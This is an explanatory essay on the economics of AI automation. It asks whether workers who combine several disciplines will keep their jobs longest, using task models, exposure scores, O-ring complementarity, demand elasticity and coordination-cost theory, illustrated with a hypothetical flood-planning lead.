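# Will interdisciplinary generalists be among the last workers automated? Tasks, jobs and the evidence

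## The claim that generalists go last, and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do a growing share of the work people do at computers, and economists, journalists and career advisers disagree about whose work AI will automate first. A common answer is that AI will replace narrow specialists early and that people who combine several fields will keep their work longest. The idea predates today's chatbots. According to an article in the magazine Inverse, the journalist David Epstein argued an early form of it in his book *Range* (2019), saying that the workers of the future will have to learn to be generalists. Epstein based this on research on learning, telling the business-school magazine Knowledge at Wharton that people with more varied training cope better with unfamiliar kinds of problems.

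By 2026 the claim had the support of Simon Johnson, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, who thinks a general-purpose technology calls for "general-purpose nerds" (Ma, 2026, *As AI creates more entrepreneurs and a skills mismatch, Gen Z faces…*). His example is someone who masters the latest AI over a weekend, interviews people face to face on Monday, reads an old, undigitised book on Wednesday and hands a minister a one-page memo on Friday. The same article cites the market economist Ed Yardeni, who took the opposite view and wrote that companies are replacing generalists with specialised talent.

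Johnson and Yardeni disagree less than they seem to, because they use "generalist" differently. Yardeni's evidence was a shortage of people for highly specialised openings and the rising share of technology job advertisements that ask for explicit AI skills (75 per cent in June 2026), so a "generalist" there is roughly an applicant without a particular technical skill. Johnson meant a person who does several unlike things in one week and combines the results, and also listed laboratory science, which is highly specialised, among the jobs that AI is unlikely to replace. Much of the dispute over generalists comes from similar differences in meaning, and the evidence is hard to weigh until the terms are defined.

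### What "generalist" and "last" can mean

An interdisciplinary generalist is a worker whose job draws on several disciplines, while a specialist's job draws mainly on one. A hypothetical generalist is the flood-planning lead in a river town, who reads forecasts of how high the water will rise, works out what a wall or a reservoir would cost and which budget could pay for it, checks each scheme against planning law, consults the residents whose gardens the wall would cross, and recommends one scheme to the council. This job combines hydrology, budgeting, planning law and public consultation, which are separate bodies of knowledge with different training and standards of evidence. The hydrologist who builds the river model is a specialist.

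People also use "generalist" in a different sense, for anyone whose job contains many different tasks. A school secretary may have twenty tasks and need no academic discipline for any of them, while a tax lawyer may have fifteen that all fall under tax law. The economists Alex Imas and Soumitra Shukla call the number of tasks in a job its dimensionality. In their paper *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the argument that such jobs are safe rests mostly on this number. A firm that automates one task out of twenty still needs somebody for the other nineteen, whereas a firm that automates the only task in a job needs nobody. If this argument is right, having many tasks protects the school secretary and the tax lawyer as well as the flood-planning lead.

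A generalist can also be an employee who moves between roles. In *Salarymen, specialists, and small businesses*, Noah Smith uses the model of the Japanese "salaryman", whose company might rotate him from personnel to accounting to product design. Smith expects firms to want such people to fill the shifting gaps in what AI can do. A salaryman may do only one thing at a time, and may know the company far better than any discipline. Popular writing often means something vaguer than any of these. Shipper, in *Why Generalists Own the Future*, describes the generalist as a curious and adaptable problem-solver, which is a temperament more than a job, and a specialist can have it too.

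Some people who favour breadth favour it only in certain jobs. *AI rewards generalists who can build new skills*, a letter from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, holds that automation leaves room for people to play broader roles in some jobs, but that a career in others still means increasing specialisation, as it might for a doctor who concentrates on a single condition.

"Last" is also ambiguous, since it can mean later than other workers or never. Evidence that something slows the automation of generalists' jobs by some years is enough to support the first claim, but the second requires work that stays with people however good the machines become. *A taxonomy of jobs deeply resistant to TAI automation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes close to the second claim. It lists jobs that it predicts will resist automation even after AI outperforms people in all forms of cognitive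 and physical labour.

The two readings have very different economic consequences. 80,000 Hours' *How not to lose your job to AI*, a guide from a careers charity, cites a model by the research group Epoch AI in which average wages first rise about tenfold, because the tasks that machines cannot yet do hold back everything else, and then collapse in the late 2030s as machines take over the last of those tasks. If people remain necessary for even 1 per cent of tasks, wages in the same model keep rising indefinitely. Both results depend on the model's default assumptions. The 1 per cent case also assumes that everyone moves into the remaining tasks, so it would not help a flood-planning lead who cannot do that work.

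When automation takes a long time to reduce employment in a job, people can easily mistake the delay for permanence. 80,000 Hours recounts that after cash machines spread in the 1990s, the number of tellers in an American bank branch fell from 21 to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened many more of them, and the total number of tellers rose for two decades. Anyone looking at the data in 2005 would have wrongly concluded that the job was safe. The number of tellers peaked in 2008 and then declined, probably because online banking removed much of the need for branches.

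### The task framework

Most economists who study automation start from tasks rather than jobs. *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market* (Autor and Price, 2013) gives the usual definitions: a task is a unit of work activity that produces output, and a skill is a worker's stock of capabilities for performing tasks. Reading a scan and drafting a contract are both tasks. A job is the set of tasks an employer pays one person to do, and an occupation is a category of similar jobs in official statistics. The standard American catalogue is O\*NET, a government database that divides the US economy into 1,016 occupations and about 19,000 tasks, including 17 for software developers. Automation means a machine does a task in a person's place, and augmentation means it helps a person do the task.

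The approach owes much of its influence to *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003), which examines why computers seemed to raise the demand for educated workers. The paper proposes taking a "machine's-eye" view of work, treating it as a series of tasks and identifying which of them a computer could perform. It concludes that computers can perform routine tasks, which a machine can do by following explicit programmed rules, such as a bookkeeper's calculations or monitoring temperatures in a steel mill. Nonroutine tasks are those whose rules nobody understands well enough to write down, such as persuading someone or solving a new problem, which people do without being able to say exactly how.

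Their model fits on one line. Write R for the labour that goes into routine tasks, N for the labour that goes into nonroutine tasks, C for computer capital and b for a number between 0 and 1. Output Q is then

Q = (R + C)^(1−b) × N^b

The formula adds computers and routine workers together, so one can replace the other. It multiplies that sum by nonroutine work, so more of one makes the other more productive. Suppose b is one half and a firm has 4 units of each kind of labour and no computers. Its output is the square root of 4 × 4, which is 4. If computers become cheap and the firm installs 12 units of them, output rises to the square root of 16 × 4, which is 8. Before the computers, an extra unit of either kind of labour added about 0.5 to output. Afterwards, an extra unit of nonroutine work adds about 1, twice as much as before, while an extra unit of routine work adds about 0.25, half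 as much.

To test this, Autor and colleagues matched official descriptions of job requirements with data on American workers from 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s on, routine work shrank and nonroutine analytic and interactive work grew, mostly in the industries that computerised fastest. They estimate that the model explains 60 per cent of the shift in demand towards college-educated labour between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that 60 per cent came from changes within occupations that kept the same name, which a count of job titles would not show.

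The task framework offers little direct comfort to generalists. In this model, workers fare better when their work is nonroutine, regardless of how many disciplines it draws on. A hydrologist who faces a river that behaves like no other is as well placed as the flood-planning lead. The claim about generalists needs the further premise that combining fields is itself hard to reduce to rules or to learn from examples.

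The line between routine and nonroutine tasks has also moved. The 2003 paper gave driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque as examples of tasks that could not be reduced to programmable rules, and described nonroutine cognitive tasks as not "(yet)" lending themselves to computers. Modern AI learns from examples, so nobody has to write the rules down. 80,000 Hours now lists driving a taxi more safely than a person among the things AI can do. So it would be unwise to treat any list of nonroutine tasks as permanent, even if interdisciplinary work is on it.

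Later work also accounts for new tasks. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) distinguish a displacement effect, in which machines take over tasks from labour, from a reinstatement effect, in which new tasks arise that people do. A third effect is that automation makes output cheaper, so buyers want more of it and firms need more labour for whatever they have not automated, as with bank branches in the 1990s. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slow growth of American employment over the three decades before their paper to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. In *AI and jobs*, a review of the research, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) likewise say that whether a technology creates or destroys jobs depends on how far it automates work, how much extra demand it brings and whether new tasks emerge.

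*Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) compared 500 groups of American workers, defined by education, age, sex, race and place of birth, between 1980 and 2016. When a group lost 10 per cent of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by 12 per cent relative to other groups and its hours per person fell by about 8 per cent. When a group gained 10 per cent in new tasks, its relative wages rose by 8.5 per cent and its hours by 26 per cent.

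They also warn against calling every technology that works alongside people "augmenting". A tool that speeds up some of workers' present tasks can lower their pay if buyers do not want much more of what those tasks produce, whereas new tasks for labour always raise wages in their model. So even if AI only "helps" the flood-planning lead, it could still lower the lead's pay.

### What an exposure score measures

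To study which occupations AI will affect, researchers usually compute an exposure score, which estimates how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. The best-known method comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Human raters and the AI model GPT-4 separately judged whether access to a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, would at least halve the time a piece of work takes without loss of quality. Quality counts as unchanged if whoever receives the work would not notice or care that AI had helped. Work is classed as E1 if the language model alone would save that much time, E2 if it would need further software built on top of it, and E0 (no exposure) otherwise.

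Here is how the flood-planning lead's job might look if O\*NET listed it with five tasks. Both the job and the ratings are invented. O\*NET marks some tasks as core to an occupation and others as supplemental.

| Task | Type | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Run the river model for each storm and write up the results | core | E2 |
| Cost each scheme and draft the budget | core | E1 |
| Check each scheme against planning law and draft the application | core | E1 |
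| Sort and summarise residents' written comments | supplemental | E1 |
| Meet residents, weigh the evidence and recommend a scheme | core | E0 |

Eloundou and colleagues turn such ratings into three scores. The lowest, α, counts only the E1 tasks, which are three out of five, or 60 per cent. The middle one, β, adds half of the E2 tasks, because the extra software would take investment, and gives 70 per cent. The highest, ζ, counts E1 and E2 tasks in full and gives 80 per cent. For most of their results by occupation, they also give core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones, which changes the lead's three scores to 56, 67 and 78 per cent. The same ratings can therefore give an exposure of anywhere from 56 to 80 per cent, depending on the score and the weighting.

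Suppose a newspaper picks the highest figure and reports that flood planning is "80 per cent exposed". Imagine a region with ten leads who each spend eight hours a week on each of the five tasks. AI halves the time for the four exposed tasks, so a week's work that took 40 hours now takes 24. If nothing else changes, the region can do the same planning with six leads, a loss of 40 per cent. A reader of the newspaper may well conclude that eight out of ten flood planners will lose their jobs.

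But somebody also has to check what the AI produces, and if this new task takes four hours a week, the region needs seven leads. Flood plans have also become cheaper. If towns respond by ordering 50% more of them, the region needs ten and a half leads, slightly more than it started with. Whether they do depends on the demand elasticity, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent. Imas and Shukla explain that a firm ends up hiring if the elasticity is above one and cuts jobs if it is below one. The elasticity could be low in flood planning. 80,000 Hours points out that a person who files one tax return a year will still file only one if the price halves, and a town with one river may likewise want only one flood plan.

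For 80 per cent exposure to mean 80 per cent fewer jobs, AI would have to do the four tasks completely, rather than just halve the time they take. The tasks would also have to take equal hours, no new tasks could appear, demand would have to stay flat, and the employer would have to be able to give ten people's remaining task to two. That could happen somewhere, but the score does not predict it, since a task that takes half the time with AI and a task that AI takes over entirely both count as E1. Eloundou and colleagues state that exposure does not distinguish work that AI would augment from work that it would displace.

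The same paper adds to the confusion with a second 80 per cent figure, its estimate of the share of American workers in occupations where at least a tenth of the tasks are exposed. Eloundou and colleagues put the share in occupations with at least half of their tasks exposed at 19 per cent. Both estimates date from 2023, and Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) argue that the scores' limitations have grown as people have used them in later debates.

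A more recent estimate is higher, though it uses a laxer threshold. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, had a language model play a worker, break each task into steps and estimate how much time a chatbot would save on each step. In 47 per cent of occupations, AI could save at least a quarter of the time on at least half of the tasks. This figure is probably too low by now, since it leaves out AI agents that operate software by themselves. Yet for 79 per cent of the tasks that passed the threshold, Wan and colleagues found little or no use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that such measures assess whether a task can feasibly be automated and ignore much of what determines the "likelihood and speed" of adoption.

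A more basic limitation for the claim about generalists is that the scores are averages over tasks, while breadth of knowledge is a property of the worker and of how the tasks fit together. Two jobs can have the same score even if one draws on a single discipline and the other on four.

### AI as a generalist

The main objection to the claim is that an AI model trained on text from every field is a far broader generalist than any person. 80,000 Hours compared access to the best AI of 2025 to having a team of expert advisers on any topic at all hours. The flood-planning lead may have needed fifteen years to become competent in four fields, while a language model can answer questions in all four, and in soil chemistry and insurance law if they turn out to matter. On this view, people should not rely on breadth to protect their jobs, because these systems have had it from the start.

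The objection could hold even if AI does not replace the lead outright. A hydrologist who can use an AI model to explain planning law and draft the budget may no longer need a generalist colleague to connect the fields. The generalist could then lose work to specialists who use AI to cover other fields. Some evidence points this way, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report findings that AI can help teams work across disciplines.

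Eloundou and colleagues wrote in 2023 that current trends, taken to their limit, suggest language models that may be able to execute any task people typically do at a computer. IC² Institute's *Will AI Really Replace Our Jobs?* describes an artificial general intelligence that outperforms people in every domain, leaving them no higher-level work to move into, though it still predicts some demand for human labour. Such systems would directly threaten the "never" reading of the claim. The "later" reading could survive, but only if something other than knowledge delays the automation of the generalist's job for longer than the specialist's.

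Defenders of the generalist can answer that knowing four fields is different from deciding between them. A wall may work best in the river model but exceed the budget, and residents may fight the affordable scheme in court. Deciding what to do when evidence, methods and aims from different fields conflict might be called integrative judgement, and the table above rates this part of the lead's job E0. This answer is reasonable, but it concedes that breadth of knowledge alone no longer sets the lead apart from AI. The lead's future then depends on AI being worse at integrative judgement, or on the council having some other reason to leave the decision with a person.

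## How automating some tasks changes the value of the others

Suppose AI can do all of the flood-planning lead's work except the fifth task, which is to meet residents, weigh the evidence and recommend a scheme. Whether this makes the lead more or less valuable to the council depends on how the five tasks combine into a flood plan.

### Adding tasks and multiplying them

In the simpler view, doing one task better or worse doesn't affect the others, so the effect of AI on a job is a weighted average of its effects on the tasks. Exposure scores work this way. If machines take over four of a job's five equal tasks, 80 per cent of the job has gone by this measure.

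Averaging the quality of a worker's tasks suits some jobs fairly well. If a school secretary orders the wrong paper, the attendance register is still just as accurate. But averaging works badly for flood planning, because a wall of the right height and price is useless if planning law forbids it. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the similar examples of a cook who follows most of a recipe and a programmer whose code only partly works. In such jobs the tasks are complements, meaning that each becomes more valuable when someone does the others better, and it makes more sense to multiply their qualities than to average them.

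The economist Michael Kremer set out this idea in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose a good takes five steps to make, each done at a quality of 0.9, where 1 is perfect. The average quality is 0.9, but the product of the five qualities is 0.59. If the workers improve every step to 0.99, the average rises by a tenth and the product rises to 0.95, a gain of 61 per cent. If one step then fails completely, the average falls by a fifth and the product falls to zero.

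David Autor concluded in 2015 that when machines make some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster, the remaining human steps become more valuable. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes the passage.

Whether tasks add or multiply also changes forecasts for the whole economy. According to *The Work That Remains*, a post by The Scaffold, a company that sells job assessments, Anthropic estimated in January 2026 that AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth if tasks are separate, but 0.7 to 0.9 points if they are complements. The lower figure comes from assuming that tasks are complements, so it is not evidence for the O-ring idea, though The Scaffold treats it as confirmation.

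### The model step by step

In January 2026 two economists applied Kremer's idea to a single worker with limited time. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, start with a job of n tasks and a worker who has h hours. Each hour produces a units of quality, whatever the task. All tasks count equally, so the worker does best to divide the time evenly. Each task then gets h/n hours and reaches a quality of a·h/n, and output is n of these qualities multiplied together:

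output before = (a·h/n)^n

The firm then rents machines for k of the tasks. Each machine delivers a fixed quality θ (theta), and the worker no longer spends any time on those tasks. The worker spreads the full h hours over the n − k tasks that remain:

output after = θ^k × (a·h/(n−k))^(n−k)

Each remaining task now gets more time, so its quality goes up. This is the focus effect. To find when output rises, set the second expression greater than the first, divide both sides by the worker's part of the second expression and take the k-th root:

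θ > (a·h/n) × ((n−k)/n)^((n−k)/k)

The term a·h/n is the quality the worker used to reach on each task. It is multiplied by a term that is less than 1 as long as the worker keeps at least one task, so a machine can be worse than the person it replaces and still raise output. In a job with ten tasks, the machines need only 39 per cent of the worker's former quality if they take one task, 50 per cent if they take five and 77 per cent if they take nine. The extra time for the worker's remaining tasks multiplies output by 2.6 when a machine takes one task and by ten when machines take nine, but the larger gain has to make up for nine poor machines instead of one.

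The flood-planning lead again spends eight hours a week on each of five tasks. Each task has a quality of 1, and output is the product of the five qualities, so it is also 1. Suppose machines that are 80 per cent as good as the lead take over four of the tasks. The product of those four qualities falls to 0.8^4, or 0.41. But the lead can now spend all 40 hours on residents and the recommendation, which raises the quality of that work to 5. Output is 0.41 × 5, or about 2, so the plan is about twice as good even though the machines are worse than the lead at all four tasks. If the machines were only 67 per cent as good as the lead, output would stay at 1, and at 60 per cent it would fall to 0.65.

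These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that five times the hours bring five times the quality. A lead probably learns more from the first evening with residents than from the fifth. If quality rises only with the square root of the hours, 40 hours make the recommendation 2.2 times as good, not five times. The machines then have to be 82 per cent as good as the lead to break even, so machines that are 80 per cent as good make the plan slightly worse.

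The worker also has to spend the freed time on the right task. In *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, Gans (2026) studies workers who put extra hours into the tasks they enjoy. A lead who loves hydrology might spend the freed hours checking the river model, and the council's payroll would not change.

### Why automation can come in lumps

Because task qualities multiply, the gain from automating one task depends on which other tasks machines already do. The table applies the same formula to the lead, assuming machines are exactly as good as the lead used to be.

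| Tasks done by machines | Lead's hours on each remaining task | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 2.44 |
| 2 | 13.3 | 4.63 |
| 3 | 20 | 6.25 |
| 4 | 40 | 5.00 |
| 5 | none | 1.00 |

The first machine adds 1.44 to output and the second adds 2.19. Suppose renting a machine costs 1.7 per task, in the same units. One machine loses the council money, but two together add more than they cost. If the machines were only 95 per cent as good, two would lose money as well. A small improvement, from 95 to 100 per cent, therefore moves the council straight from renting no machines to renting two. Gans and Goldfarb show more generally that firms may have to adopt automation in bundles even when the machines improve smoothly.

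The lower half of the table is more encouraging for the lead. Giving a fourth task to a machine reduces output, because a lead with 20 hours for it does it two and a half times as well as the machine. Because of the focus effect, the next machine has to perform better to raise output.

In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) attribute sudden jumps to a different cause, the effort of checking AI's work. In their model, a person has to check any step that AI does on its own, but when AI does several steps in a row, the person checks only the last one. A data scientist might let AI fetch the data, run the analysis and draft the report, and then read only the report. Adding a neighbouring step to such a chain requires no extra checking, though it makes the chain less likely to succeed. So a firm may give AI a step that a person would do better because it sits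 between two steps that AI does well.

Demirer and colleagues' data fit this. When similar steps appear in different workflows, AI is more likely to do the step in workflows where it also does the neighbouring ones. O\*NET does not record the order of an occupation's tasks, so they had to use a language model to order them, but they also report results from business processes that practitioners had ordered themselves.

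One difficult task may not protect a job if it falls between tasks that AI can do. For example, checking a scheme against planning law comes between costing it and drafting the application. The council may let AI do all three in one go, even if the lead is better at the legal check. The recommendation is safer, partly because it comes at the end, where somebody has to look at the result anyway.

### Pay and the last 10 per cent

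Gans and Goldfarb also find that workers' income can rise when machines take over part of a job, because the machines make the bottleneck tasks more valuable. These are the tasks that limit the value of the whole output until someone does them well. In the example with 80 per cent machines, the lead produces twice as much in a week, so if the machines' rent is low enough, the council could pay it and still raise the lead's salary. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores overstate job losses wherever tasks are complements.

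Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a popular version of this argument on 5 May 2026. Recalling arguments by Imas and the economist Torsten Slok, he said that when AI automates 90 per cent of a job, the other 10 per cent "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do", and people's productivity goes up about tenfold (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*).

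In the O-ring model, automating nine of a job's ten tasks raises output tenfold if the machines do them as well as the worker did. If the machines are 90 per cent as good, output rises to only 3.9 times its original level, and at 77 per cent the gain disappears.

Amodei qualified the remark almost immediately, adding that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause a big disruption. In June, he wrote in a policy essay that large and lasting job losses remain quite likely, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026). The May remark was therefore not a forecast that most jobs are safe.

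The arithmetic also leaves out how many people will do the expanded 10 per cent. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of lawyers who no longer have to review routine documents. They may spend the time on strategy and attract more clients, or there may be less legal work and fewer lawyers.

### How demand decides the number of workers

Imas and Shukla illustrate the problem with a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. The workers become ten times as productive, and the price falls. If customers still want ten calculators a day, the firm needs only one worker and dismisses the other nine. If customers want many more at the lower price, the firm hires more workers.

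A simple formula covers the cases in between. Let output per worker rise by a factor g, and suppose the firm cuts its price by the same factor. If the demand elasticity is a constant e, customers buy g^e times as many calculators. Each worker makes g times as many, so the firm needs g^e ÷ g, or g^(e−1), times as many workers as before. Starting with ten workers, the results are roughly these:

| Demand elasticity | Workers needed if each makes 2 a day | Workers needed if each makes 10 a day |
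|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 3 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 14 | 32 |

The tenfold gain that Amodei described could therefore reduce ten jobs to three or increase them to 32. Optimists often call the second outcome an example of Jevons' paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient.

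But elasticity rarely stays constant over such a large fall in price. People who buy twice as many calculators when the price halves may not want any more when it halves again, so the larger the jump in productivity, the riskier it is to rely on demand to protect jobs. New demand also takes time to appear, as Lichtenberg notes, and workers can lose their jobs in the meantime.

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. The number of scans rose by 16 per cent, while the number each radiologist read in a month nearly doubled, so output per worker on this one task grew much faster than the amount of work. Patient deaths did not change. If the two increases cover the same scans, roughly 40 per cent fewer radiologists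 read them in a given month. The others may well have moved to different scans, so this is not a measure of lost jobs.

The focus effect depends on the flood-planning lead spending all 40 hours on one recommendation and on the council valuing the improvement. If the council just wants a cheaper plan of the same quality as before, and machines match that quality on the other four tasks, the recommendation still takes eight hours, so one lead can serve five towns in 40 hours.

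### Truck drivers and consultants

Imas and Shukla argue in their essay that a firm recovers more of what it spends on installing AI if it can do without the worker altogether. They imagine a system that costs $10 million and automates one task.

Suppose the firm has 200 workers who cost $80,000 a year each. If the task is their whole job, the system saves $16 million a year and pays for itself in under eight months. If it is one of twenty tasks that take equal time, the system frees 5 per cent of each worker's time, worth $0.8 million a year in total, and takes twelve and a half years to pay for itself.

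The same example shows a weakness in the argument, because a firm that frees 5 per cent of 200 people's time could also dismiss ten of them and share out their remaining work. Having many tasks does more to keep an occupation from disappearing than to keep each person in it from losing their job.

Imas and Shukla use this argument to conclude that truck drivers are more at risk than management consultants, even though consultants look far more exposed to AI because so much of their work happens on a computer. A consultant's tasks include research, data analysis, presentations, client meetings and team coordination, so once AI prepares the slides, the consultant can spend more time with clients. A long-haul driver mainly drives, since other people handle the loading and logistics, so little of the job remains once trucks can drive themselves reliably. Imas and Shukla therefore think the roughly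 3 million Americans who drive trucks deserve more concern than they get.

So far, trucking has been slow to follow this prediction. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, writes that driving a known motorway route looks easy to automate, but self-driving trucks seemed close to success for about ten years without getting far. By June 2026, Aurora's autonomous vehicles had driven 440,000 miles, and one freight carrier had agreed to buy 500. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reports a target of 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026. Even if each truck did the work of several drivers, production would have to be much faster to displace a large share of 3 million people.

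Cost is a further obstacle. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) classes driving and warehouse work as highly exposed to robots and finds that robots can do three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, though mostly in limited settings. Robots are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3 per cent of job tasks, however, and if prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 per cent. These figures are averages over all job tasks, so robots could become competitive in trucking much sooner.

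The same research also lends some support to Imas and Shukla, since pay and employment did worse over the past 50 years in jobs more exposed to robots. They may be right that firms badly want to automate trucking, but that is weak evidence of when it will happen. A job with one difficult task can outlast a job with eight easier ones, and software that can do a consultant's tasks doesn't require a new fleet of vehicles.

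### How far many tasks protect a generalist

Gans and Goldfarb's formula doesn't refer to disciplines, so the number of tasks is a poor guide to how protected interdisciplinary generalists are. By task count alone, the flood-planning lead is less protected than the tax lawyer or the school secretary, who both have more tasks. Drawing on several fields may still protect the lead indirectly. The lead's tasks all feed into one decision, so their qualities plausibly multiply, whereas many of the secretary's tasks are separate. But a tax lawyer's tasks can depend on one another just as closely within a single discipline.

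Counting tasks is also somewhat arbitrary. "Driving" could count as one task, or merging, reversing into a loading bay and watching for ice could count as three. Splitting it up does not make the driver's job more secure if one system learns to do all three. A worker's protection depends on how many separate advances it takes before machines can do everything in the job.

The chance that a job keeps at least one task depends on whether its tasks are automated independently. Suppose that each task has a 90 per cent chance of being automated by some date. If the tasks are independent, the chance that at least one remains is 10 per cent for a job with one task, 41 per cent for a job with five and 88 per cent for a job with twenty. If the same advance automates all of them, the chance is 10 per cent in every case. Office work probably lies somewhere in between, because general-purpose AI models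 tend to improve at many things at once. The lead is better off if meeting residents requires something that the other four tasks do not.

The focus effect requires at least one task that people do better or more cheaply than machines. Marginal Revolution's *O-Ring Automation* (2026), a blog post about Gans and Goldfarb's paper, takes their results as a further sign that labour's share of income is unlikely to collapse. That conclusion goes beyond the results, which concern partial automation.

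In other models, complementary tasks can all end up automated. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines become more productive as they gather data, and more capital goes to the tasks for which data are scarce. If machine productivity grows without limit as data accumulate, machines eventually do every task. A bottleneck makes human work valuable, but it also gives firms a reason to spend money on removing the bottleneck.

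*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) examines what happens to workers' total income during the transition to such an economy. Income holds up if the remaining human work gains value at least as fast as its range shrinks, and collapses otherwise.

An individual worker's job could disappear suddenly. A reader commenting on Imas and Shukla's essay warns white-collar workers that they will become more and more valuable "until suddenly, you're not". The commenter argues that firms have little reason to automate a job of twenty tasks until other firms have developed machines for nineteen of them. The job then has only one task left, and firms have a very strong incentive to automate it.

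The lead's case shows how this could happen. Machines do four tasks as well as the lead once did, and output is 5 units. If each unit is worth £1,000 a week to the council and the lead costs £1,000 a week, the council is £4,000 a week better off with the lead, leaving aside the cost of the machines. A machine that did the fifth task as well as the lead originally did would produce output worth only £1,000 a week. The council would therefore keep the lead until that machine was four times as good, and the machine's progress before then would have no visible effect on the lead's job.

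If the lead's pay has meanwhile risen to £3,000, the machine needs to be only twice as good. Gans makes the related point that once full automation becomes credible, the effect on wages is harder to predict, because the worker's contribution may become more valuable while the firm's alternative to the worker also improves. If the council never wanted a better plan than the original, a machine that matches the lead's old work is enough.

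One occupation can end abruptly without everyone losing their work at the same time. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of a job, even if AI systems learn to improve themselves. Different jobs have different last tasks, and employers will not all adopt the necessary machines in the same year. That would spread out the losses across the economy, but the flood-planning lead would still have no warning of when the fifth task will be automated.

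## Why employers keep different tasks in one job

The council could divide the flood-planning lead's work among a hydrologist, an accountant, a planning lawyer and someone who is good with residents. Each would know their own field better than the lead does. The O-ring model assumes one worker does every task, so it doesn't explain why the council pays one person to be fairly good at all four. If AI removes the reason for keeping these tasks in one job, the council could split up the lead's job.

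### What limits specialisation

The standard explanation comes from Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, which first appeared in 1992. Specialists produce more per head than people who do everything, because people get better at tasks when they concentrate on fewer of them. But specialists have to coordinate, and they misunderstand one another, may slack when they receive only a small share of what the team earns, and can each hold up the rest. These costs grow with the number of specialists, so it pays to divide the work further only while the extra output is worth more than the extra coordination costs. Becker and Murphy think that in modern economies these costs limit specialisation more often than the size of the market does, which was Adam Smith's explanation.

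A simple version of their model shows how sensitive jobs can be to this cost. Suppose each member of a flood-planning team of n people produces 10√n, and dealing with each colleague costs that member c:

net output per person = 10√n − c(n − 1)

If the coordination cost c is 5, someone who works alone produces 10, while each member of a pair produces only 9.1 after coordination costs, so the council does best with one generalist. If c halves to 2.5, each member of a pair produces 11.6 and each member of a team of four produces 12.5, the most for any team size, so the council does best to replace the generalist's job with four specialist ones.

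Growth in knowledge has a similar effect. If people can learn to do twice as much in every field, the 10 in the formula becomes 20, and four is again the best team size even if c stays at 5. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why doctors have specialised. Probably no more than 15 per cent of physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75 per cent of American physicians when Becker and Murphy wrote. Most paediatricians still treat all childhood diseases, though, because parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several paediatricians if each treated only some diseases. Some paediatricians do specialise in diseases that take a great deal of knowledge to detect and treat, such as childhood cancer.

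Becker and Murphy also discuss people who work across disciplines. An economist and a lawyer can do research together, but one person trained in both fields avoids the work of coordinating. More people take joint degrees in law and economics than in health economics, because a medical degree takes much more time and money than a law degree. So an employer should want one person to cover two fields when specialists find it hard to work together and the second field doesn't take too much time or money to learn. AI may favour specialists by helping a hydrologist and a lawyer understand each other, but it may also favour generalists by helping the hydrologist learn some law.

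### Weak and strong bundles

Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, apply similar reasoning to the division of work between people and AI. They model a job with two tasks, one of which AI can do. The firm can have AI help the worker with that task, or have AI do it alone and keep a person for the other. The job is a weak bundle if separating the tasks costs the firm little. AI then takes over one task, and the human job shrinks. In a strong bundle, where separation is expensive, AI improves the work, but the person still does both tasks and keeps a larger share of what customers pay.

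Suppose a worker spends 20 hours on each of two tasks, and AI assistance halves the time for one, so the whole job takes 30 hours. If AI did that task alone, the worker would need 20 hours for the other task, plus time to brief the AI and pass work back and forth. If this hand-off takes 4 hours, the total is 24 and the firm splits the job. If it takes 15, the total is 35 and the firm keeps the job whole. The AI's capability and the job's exposure score would be the same in both cases.

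Workers in a weak bundle don't necessarily lose out. Garicano and colleagues find that AI displaces them in the usual way only when demand for the product is sufficiently inelastic, meaning that lower prices attract few new buyers.

Travel agents had a weak bundle of tasks, according to Garicano's *The task is not the job*, a post in the newsletter Silicon Continent. Websites could easily take over flight searches and ticketing, and the number of agents is now more than 60 per cent below its peak in the dot-com boom. The agents who stayed moved upmarket and charged fees for planning personalised trips, which Garicano considers the strong part of the job. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 per cent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 per cent in 2025.

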